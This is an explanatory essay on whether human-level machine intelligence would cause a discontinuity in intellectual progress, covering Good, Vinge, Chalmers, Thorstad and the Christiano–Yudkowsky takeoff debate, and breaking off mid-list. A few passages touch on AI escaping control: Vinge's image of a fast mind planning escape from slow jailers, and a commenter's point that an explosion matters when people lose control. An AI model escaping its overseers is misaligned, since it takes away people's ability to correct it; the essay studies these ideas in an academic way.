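# Does human-level machine intelligence mark a discontinuity in intellectual progress?

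## What would count as a discontinuity

Human-level machine intelligence means AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, including proving theorems, designing engines, planning experiments and writing software. Intellectual progress is the rate at which the world gains knowledge, proofs, designs and methods. The British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the American computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993 argued that machines able to match human thinkers would soon design better machines, and that intellectual progress would then accelerate beyond anything in earlier history. Critics of the argument expect the effect to be more like adding a great many tireless, well-read researchers. The world would learn faster, perhaps much faster, but the growth of knowledge would not break with its past.

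Both camps can agree that the change would be big. They disagree about how it would unfold, and "discontinuity" can mean several very different patterns of change.

### Why human level looked special

For most of history, people did all the research that improves machines, so machines improved only as fast as people could manage. A machine as good as the researchers could take over their work, and each improvement would then speed up the next. The result is usually called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. On this reasoning, the human level matters only because it is the level of the people who do AI research.

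If the discontinuity would come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, general parity with people is probably the wrong threshold. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that the loop requires AI that is human-level at some tasks, above all AI development, and that such AI may exist well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general. Later work often starts from this narrower threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, is about machines that automate AI research and development, whatever else they can do.

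According to an older intuition, AI would pass quickly through the human range, because human brains are nearly identical in design and the distance from a dull person to Einstein might therefore be tiny on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, defends a view of this kind. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects records of game-playing programs that help check it. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about forty to get from respectable amateur to world class. Progress was faster on the quiz show Jeopardy, where it took two or three years to get from the lower champion level to beating the best players. These are narrow skills,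 mostly board games, and people wrote all the improvements. The record is decent evidence that the human range is wide, but much weaker evidence of how fast a machine would cross it while improving itself.

### Four shapes

A hypothetical index of the world's yearly output of new knowledge has a value of 1 today and grows 5% a year, so it doubles about every 14 years without any AI effect. Nobody has such an index, and the numbers only illustrate the shapes of growth curves. The example then adds the arrival of human-level AI.

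A level effect is a one-time gain after which growth returns to its earlier rate. If the index starts at 1, jumps tenfold once and then goes back to growing 5% a year, it reaches about 16 after ten years, compared with 1.6 without the jump. It stays at ten times what it would otherwise have been.

A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If growth rises to 50% a year and stays there, the index reaches about 58 after ten years, and the gap keeps widening.

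Under continuous acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising, with no jump at any date. It might be 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 15% in the third and so on. In this example, the index reaches about 11 after ten years.

Singular growth is a stronger kind of acceleration, in which the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling happens at 5% a year, it takes 14.2 years. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next takes 7.1 years and the one after that 3.6, and the infinite series adds up to 28.4 years. After the first ten years, the index has not yet doubled.

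| Outcome | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect (5% a year) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Level effect (tenfold jump, then 5%) | 16 | 27 | 39 |
| Growth effect (50% a year) | 58 | 3,300 | 85,000 |
| Continuous acceleration (5%, 10%, 15% ...) | 11 | 3,200 | 1.9 million |
| Singular growth (doubling times halve) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 70 |

The singular path, in the bottom row, matches the path with no AI effect for its first 14 years. At year 28 it is still far behind the growth effect, but within the next five months it passes every finite number. Someone ranking these outcomes from a decade of data could easily get the order wrong.

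AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress well above the extrapolated trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. A single step worth ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one worth more than a hundred is large. A tenfold jump against a 5% trend is worth about 47 years, so the level effect is a moderate discontinuity, and the only discontinuity in the table. Under the growth effect, each year after the kink brings a little over eight years of progress at the old rate, but the index never jumps. The two accelerating paths contain no abrupt step until the singular one reaches its impossible end. The strict definition therefore counts only the mildest long-run outcome as a discontinuity, which is not what Good and Vinge had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity,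 because each step is only a little faster than the one before, but says it could be much like one from a human point of view.

Some writers call growth "accelerating" when the absolute increase gets larger each year, as it does for an index that grows 5% a year. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes this from a stricter sense, in which the percentage rate itself rises. The stricter sense is the one that matters for the table. Thorstad also describes how steep the singular models can be. In one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at the end of month 18.

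Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to literally reach infinity; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before then. For example, a famous 1960 model of world population implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but, as Thorstad recounts, projections now level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Such a model can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the rise before it fails. Ord also warns against inferring singular growth from figures that do not show it. If some measure of AI grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the acceleration would be alarming, but the measure would stay finite at every date if the pattern continued.

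### Continuous but fast

People who reject a discontinuity often expect very rapid change. The best-known example is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed a test for a "slow takeoff" in 2018. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year one. The name is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the roughly 3% that Christiano took as normal.

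Bostrom had used "takeoff" differently, to mean the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI. A slow takeoff in his sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, compares the two definitions and notes that Bostrom's measures takeoff by AI capability, while Christiano's uses the economy. The review also distinguishes an early arrival from an abrupt one, since human-level AI could come soon and still lead gradually to stronger systems.

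Christiano argues that, as with other technologies, someone will build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI before anyone builds the extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, he argues, so growth would pass through 30% a year before reaching anything like 3,000%. History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for exceptions in estimates of gross world product and finds a clear one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The data for those periods are sparse.

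The test gives a strange ranking if we treat the index above as world output. The level effect counts as a fast takeoff, because output doubles within a year and no four-year doubling came first. The growth effect also counts as fast, on the two-year version. Singular growth counts as slow, because a doubling that takes about 3.6 years ends near year 25, roughly a year and a half before the first one-year doubling begins. The test measures whether the world gets an intermediate stage, and therefore some warning, but not how far things go afterwards.

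Whether progress is continuous also doesn't settle how dangerous its speed is. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous everywhere but dangerous to ski. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Ord makes the same point by supposing that AI makes AI research ten times faster and changes nothing else about its path. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

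Yudkowsky rejects the economic test. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he mainly expects world growth to stay near 5% a year until a powerful AI abruptly ends the world, with no year of 3,000% growth and no four-year doubling before then. He grants that every breakthrough has precursors. The first nuclear reactor was nearly critical an hour before it went critical, but it produced no useful power at that stage. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was a working aeroplane that merely flew 80% slower. He and Christiano disagree about whether an AI with 95% of the ingredients would have anything like 95% of the effect. Christiano thinks it would come close, because developers will be optimising for usefulness all along. Yudkowsky thinks the effect can jump sharply with a small change in the ingredients. His examples show that such jumps happen,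 but not how common they are in a technology that thousands of people are improving at once.

### Capability and intellectual progress

Much of this dispute mixes up three quantities that can move separately. AI capability is what the systems can do. Intellectual progress is what the world comes to know and is able to make. World output, the quantity in Christiano's test, tends to respond late.

Capability can grow faster than the other two. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, those who expect a rapid takeoff think an intelligence explosion could happen inside AI laboratories, before much economic use and where outside observers could not see it. Even with full access to the new systems, other steps may delay results. In Yudkowsky's example, cutting vaccine design from a day to an hour gains almost nothing when approval and deployment take up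 the remaining time. Knowledge can also grow faster while capability stands still. If AI systems stopped improving tomorrow, people could still run many more copies of them on unsolved problems.

Output lags partly because of arithmetic. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of the total and doubles every year while the rest grows 3% a year, the whole economy grows by less than 6% in the sixth year and about 45% in the eleventh. Anyone who watched only the total would report a sudden break, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

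There is also no agreed scale for measuring capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord explains, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is more correct. Some measures can even go to infinity without much else changing. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Acceleration in one such measure is therefore weak evidence about the pace of science, though it may be good evidence about the tasks the measure covers.

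### Whether there is one human level

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that "human-level" is a shifting and vague standard, and arguably an unprincipled one. It shifts because people treat a skill as weaker evidence of intelligence once machines have it, as they did with chess. It is vague because nobody can say how to weigh superhuman recall of text against errors that few humans would make. It is arguably unprincipled because it takes the particular strengths of one species as the measure of intelligence in general. AI is likely to be what they call strange intelligence, superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, sometimes within a single field. Any single score for such a system depends on arbitrary weights, and equally plausible weights would give a very different score.

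Recent disagreement over whether AI has already reached human level supports them. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it has. The essay's test is the broad, flexible competence of an individual person, who is also ignorant of most things and often wrong. This is a looser standard than the ability to do essentially all intellectual work. Erika Johnson, writing about the essay for the University of California, lists its three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discovery. According to the essay, leading models have reached the first two.

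The objection seriously weakens the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, because that claim only makes sense if intelligence can be measured on a numerical scale. It matters less for a threshold defined by tasks. We can ask whether machines do essentially all intellectual work as well as skilled people without a single scale of intelligence, although some cases will be unclear. We can also ask how fast the world is learning without one. Uneven ability does make it harder to believe in one decisive date. By the time a system catches up with people at their best remaining skill, it will have passed them at most others, perhaps years before, and people will already have been using it for those other parts of research.

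## The arguments of Good and Vinge and the first replies

Good's argument fills only a few sentences of a paper that is largely about how the brain represents meaning and memory. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. With the unstated steps added, the argument goes like this:

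1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design one better than itself.
6. A more intelligent machine can always outdesign a less intelligent one.
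7. So each new machine can design a better successor, and machine intelligence runs away.

Good stated the first three steps and then moved directly to the "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers added the remaining steps. He needed step 4 because a machine better than people at designing machines might still be unable to design one better than itself, and step 6 because people did not design the second machine or any after it. Even with these steps, the argument does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. It also assumes that machines able to design better machines would do so.

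The machine in step 1 is already far above human level. A machine that only equalled the best engineers would design about as well as they do, so building it would be like hiring more of them. An explosion would start at human level only if machines equal to people quickly led to machines well beyond them, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that.

### Vinge's bridge from human level

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, supplied the missing premise in a parenthesis, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". He gave no separate argument for this. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he expected the software to be so hard to write that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, the first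 human-equivalent program could run faster than a person from the start, which gives the premise some support.

Vinge's main argument was about speed. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the world. People can run "what-if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals, and would create still more intelligent machines in even less time.

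The case for comparing faster computers to the emergence of human thought is weaker than it looks. Thinking gave people a new way to search for solutions, since an engineer can reject a bad bridge design without building it. A faster computer only speeds up that method. It also can't supply facts that nobody has measured, so the accuracy of a simulated drug trial depends on what is already known about the biology.

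Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the jailers would give the prisoners more than 19,000 years to plan an escape. Vinge called a fast but human-equivalent mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, though he found it hard to say exactly how. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

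Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a problem for his claim that machines more intelligent than humans could be built "shortly thereafter", once human-equivalent ones exist. Better hardware can make a human-equivalent program weakly superhuman without any new ideas, but for strong superhumanity someone still has to work out how to build a better kind of mind. Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

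The dog may also be a poor stand-in for a person. Dogs can't write down what they learn, but people can, and they went from stone tools to computers with little change in their brains. A human-equivalent mind with a thousand years to work could therefore learn a great deal, even if it never became strongly superhuman.

Vinge considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. In that scenario, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The world would have very powerful computers and a golden age, but progress would end. His essay doesn't discuss a world in which human-level machines exist and speed up research without a runaway.

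### The 1998 exchange

Several early critics expected something like that intermediate world. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from about a dozen writers and researchers, and Vinge answered them. The futurist Max More attacked the essay most directly. He said it assumed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within a few weeks at most.

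More was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but he doubted that superintelligence would soon follow. He noted that human cognitive scientists have not yet managed to raise human intelligence, and he saw no reason why machines of the same ability would do better. He argued that faster thinking would help only to a limited extent, because a research community can already divide its thinking among many people. A fast mind would also still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring swift improvements without a radical break.

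The comparison with cognitive scientists is the weak part of More's argument, because researchers can copy, edit and rerun a program but not a brain. But he was right that Vinge had given no reason why a machine at the level of its designers should quickly find what they had missed.

More's case against an overnight transformation was mostly economic. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the productivity gains became apparent, because they first had to reorganise their work. More allowed that superintelligence might arrive abruptly, but he expected its effects on the world to be continuous and called his forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". He also conceded that purely intellectual advances might face fewer constraints. This is a large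 concession when the question is intellectual progress, because proofs and algorithms can be developed without building factories.

Vinge replied to More indirectly. On the speed of the change, he referred More to what he had told another commentator, and added that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. On the step from human level to superintelligence, he said that most people he met found human-level machines harder to believe in than what would follow. He then described a future in which even human-level machines never arrive because of "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", his name for the rule that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

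Under this rule, software effectiveness grows with the logarithm of hardware, which is very slow. If a thousandfold increase in hardware adds three units of effectiveness, a millionfold increase adds only six. Even if hardware kept doubling on schedule forever, each doubling would improve software by the same fixed amount, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that it did not define "effectiveness" quantitatively.

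He did suggest a way to tell which future was coming. If builders of large systems stuck to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology, and the most powerful systems came to seem more like animals than machines, a Singularity was likely. AI has since moved toward the second kind of method, with engineers training neural networks instead of writing out their rules. This counts against the Counterpoint as a barrier to human-level AI, but it doesn't rebut More's argument, because More never doubted that human-level AI was possible.

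The debate continued that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Hanson quoted Vinge there as expecting a fast transition because machines can run simulations faster than human "hardware" can. Vinge thought the speedup might look almost vertical compared with the human era. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years though the human brain ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century without much effect on the pace of progress. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter, and that once they made up most of it, problem-solving ability might grow with them. Hanson answered that even then the doubling time might be about two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

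Two years would still be extremely fast by the standards of economic history. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast growth must be to count as a Singularity, and on that Vinge turned out to be flexible. Joining the thread with Hanson and Finney, he reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress it brought would be harder for people to understand than past advances. Neither point mentions speed. He also ranked the possible futures from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet:

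1. A very hard (that is, very abrupt) takeoff from finely distributed computer systems.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which people and computers together become superhuman, tied with "Metaman", probably a very gentle takeoff.

Vinge, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, thus rated its failure to occur as the second most likely outcome, ahead of the slower routes. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. Hanson himself thought that a gain in thinking speed would raise output once, without raising its growth rate afterwards.

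### Chalmers's reconstruction

By the end of 1998, nobody in the exchange had given a worked-out argument for the step from human-level intelligence to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers later tried to provide one. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower standard than doing essentially all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only if no disaster, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

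Chalmers's argument sets loose time limits, with AI arriving within centuries and each later step taking at most decades. He thought that years would not be an unreasonable guess for the later steps, but his stated conclusion doesn't depend on it. Progress that took thirty years to get from AI to AI+ and another thirty to reach AI++ would fit the argument, and might not look like a break to anyone living through it.

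Chalmers expected AI+ soon after AI because he thought people would probably build AI by a method they could easily extend. Not every method can be extended. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds, but as he observed, getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. A software copy of a brain might be no smarter than the original, however accurate the copy. A learning algorithm can be extended, since its designers can improve it or train it for longer.

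This is a better defence of "shortly thereafter" than any Vinge gave, and it partly answers More, because there is no obvious reason why the methods that bring machines to human level should stop working there. But the premise doesn't require a feedback loop, since people could do all the extending themselves, and it leads only to machines somewhat better than us, which is much less than an intelligence explosion.

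The explosion comes from the last step, where Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both series start with the same step and contain only improvements, so we can't tell from a successful first round of self-improvement which one we are in.

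Proportionality alone doesn't make progress accelerate. If every generation took a year to design, intelligence would grow by a steady 10% a year and take 49 years to rise a hundredfold. Growth accelerates only if the generation time also falls. If each generation took 10% less time to design than the last, the same 49 generations would fit into just under ten years. Chalmers relied on faster hardware to shorten the generation time. The step from human level to an explosion therefore depends on the proportionality thesis, and a fast explosion also requires shorter generation times, both of which Good and Vinge assumed.

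The argument can also rest on speed alone. Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computer speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines do the research, each doubling halves the time to the next: two years, then one year, then six months, with infinitely many doublings completed in four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He added that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would probably not halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument.

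Chalmers also showed that the argument can work without a single scale of intelligence. His version requires only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If machines that program better also build machines that program better, programming ability explodes. Scientific ability explodes too only if it rises with programming ability, and Chalmers called that a substantive question. Programming ability could therefore explode without equally rapid progress in medicine or physics.

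Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already ruled this out, since each machine had to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but the whole dispute is then about whether such machines will exist. Chalmers largely accepted this, writing that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

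Chalmers had a fallback in case the thesis fails. He suggested that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if no mind could be much cleverer than ours. Weak superhumanity could then achieve nearly everything the strong kind could. This argument is hard to reconcile with Vinge's fast dog, and it gives up the self-improving loop, since the gain comes from having a lot of fast thinking available.

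A teacher in one of his audiences tested Good's reasoning with a parody. Suppose a superteacher is someone taught to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and education would explode. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity sets limits. A designer of machines can change the machine's "brain", which may be enough to save Good's argument. But the parody shows that being able to produce one's own successors doesn't guarantee a runaway, because the size of the gain passed on also matters.

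### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The softer word fits his arguments better, because they are mostly reasons to think that nobody has made the case for an explosion, which doesn't show that one won't happen.

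He first argues that the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people as people exceed mice is extraordinary, and deserves little confidence without extraordinary evidence. A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, replies that world economic growth has accelerated over the long run, so further acceleration would extend an old pattern. The reader admits that this doesn't by itself imply an explosion in intelligence. Still, it shows that the claim seems more or less extraordinary depending on the history one compares it with.

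Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and computer chips. Replacing people with machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier, because the difficulty lies in the problem. The commenter has a strong reply, which is that each improvement can be harder than the last and still come sooner if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes one and a half times as much research as the previous one, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each took three times as much research, it would take one and a half times as long. Thorstad's evidence is therefore compatible with acceleration, and the dispute is about whether the difficulty or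 the research workforce grows faster.

Bottlenecks can also hold up research, however many researchers there are. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the rest stays the same, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and machine-learning researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in which AI improves through software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. It concludes there is a good chance that limited computing power would slow the explosion only in its late stages. Even if that is too optimistic, research may speed up greatly before a bottleneck limits it.

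Physical limits would eventually constrain growth, as Thorstad says. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, heat limits how much power a chip can use, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already conceded that growth can't go on forever, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought the human brain close to the best that physics allows. He also thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+. Thorstad's examples also concern hardware, and a machine could improve its algorithms without smaller transistors. Physical limits are therefore a stronger objection to infinite growth than to a rise to well above human level.

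The objection that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs resembles Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint, but Thorstad supports it with research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and models of underground oil reserves. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

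Part of the answer is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the choice of scale decides whether the gains look linear. Chalmers had already noted that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. The commenter under *Summary* offers a better reply that doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. If AI research makes each unit of machine research cheaper quickly enough, the world gets vastly more intellectual labour, whatever scale anyone uses for intelligence. This reply is also more relevant to intellectual progress, for which output matters more than a machine's score.

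Thorstad's most damaging objections are to the positive arguments. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by arguing that a small gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both points seem right, and they leave very little evidence for the proportionality thesis.

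Bostrom's argument is somewhat stronger, because it at least states what has to happen. In his model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For singular growth, recalcitrance has to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom suggested that it had been falling, because he assumed that computing capacity had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity had risen about eighteenfold. He is also unimpressed by Bostrom's example of a machine improving by absorbing the Library of Congress, because humanity already has those books and they have helped us only to a limited extent. However, no single person has read them all, so a machine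 that had might find connections that nobody has made.

In the discussion under *Summary*, a defender of the paper and an objector disagree about how long the acceleration would have to last to count as a discontinuity. The defender compares a short burst to the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. The objector thinks a few days could be enough, because the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of what happens next. On that view, the level at which the curve flattens out matters much more than its mathematical form. A burst that ended at twice human ability could look identical in its first week to one that ended at a thousand times human ability.

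Some later defenders have settled for a more modest claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the philosophical critics, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but still treats rapid self-improvement with consequences for safety as credible. In a 2025 paper announced as *rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author define the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. That definition requires neither infinite growth nor machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, and More's surge might well satisfy it.

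## What tireless, fast and well-informed machines would add to research

More's surge doesn't depend on machines that improve themselves. Even if nobody, human or machine, ever built anything better than a human-level machine, that machine would still have four advantages over a human researcher. It never rests, it can look up almost anything that people have written down, it can run faster than a brain, and its owner can copy it. These advantages affect different parts of research, so multiplying them together overstates the gain.

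### Hours, speed and knowledge

A machine that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee on a standard 40-hour week. Running nonstop doesn't increase how much it does in each hour, or shorten the two weeks that a cell culture needs to grow. Laboratories already get some of the gain from longer hours by leaving instruments and computers running overnight.

If the machine also thinks ten times as fast as a person, it does 1,680 hours of human thinking in a week, or 42 times as much as the employee. Tenfold is the low end of the range in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He expected powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI systems at the time could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. These speeds are an imperfect guide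 to the speed of research, since a system may write fifty pages of false starts on a problem that a good mathematician solves in one.

The value of ready access to knowledge is harder to quantify. It helps most when the facts behind a discovery have been published but nobody has put them together. Amodei's example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be a general tool for editing genes. A machine that had read the whole literature might have found this use much sooner. It would also have found a huge number of connections that lead nowhere, and someone would have had to test them.

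Reading doesn't help where nobody has collected the facts. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Waiting for experiments

The factor of 42 applies only to thinking. To find the effect on a whole project, let the project take one unit of time when people do it, and let *w* be the share of that time they spend waiting for things a machine can't hurry, such as a growing culture or a clinical trial. The rest, 1 − *w*, is thinking, which the machine does *s* times faster. The project now takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

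speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If half the project is waiting and *s* is 42, the new time is 0.5 + 0.5/42, or 0.512, and the project runs only about 1.95 times as fast. If a tenth of it is waiting, the new time is 0.1 + 0.9/42, or 0.121, and the project runs about 8.2 times as fast. As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*w*, so a project that is half waiting can't run more than twice as fast, however fast the thinker.

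| Share of time spent waiting | No rest (4.2×) | No rest and 10× speed (42×) | No rest and 100× speed (420×) | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 42 | 420 | no limit |
| 1% | 4.1 | 30 | 81 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 2 |

Computer designers know this rule as Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to scientific progress in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. For example, speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks don't change.

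Better thinking may also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, since a well-designed experiment can settle in one round what would otherwise take two. Once thinking is fast and cheap, it is worth doing a lot of it to avoid a single experiment. In the project where waiting originally took half the time, halving the wait raises the speed-up from 1.95 to about 3.8, while making the machine another ten times faster raises it only to 2.0.

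The rule also describes only one project at a time. A researcher who is waiting for a culture to grow can work on something else, and a machine that thinks 42 times as fast could run dozens of projects at once. The world's yearly output of findings could therefore rise much more than twofold even if no project finished in less than half its usual time. This would require enough laboratories for all the projects, and projects that don't depend on one another's results.

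### How many researchers one company could run

It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A company pays to train an AI system once, and each further copy costs only the computing power to run it. Copies can also share what they learn. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) suggests that millions of copies could pick up missing skills very quickly if they learned from their work and pooled the results. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.)

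Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large such a workforce could be. They counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

1. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running its models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day.
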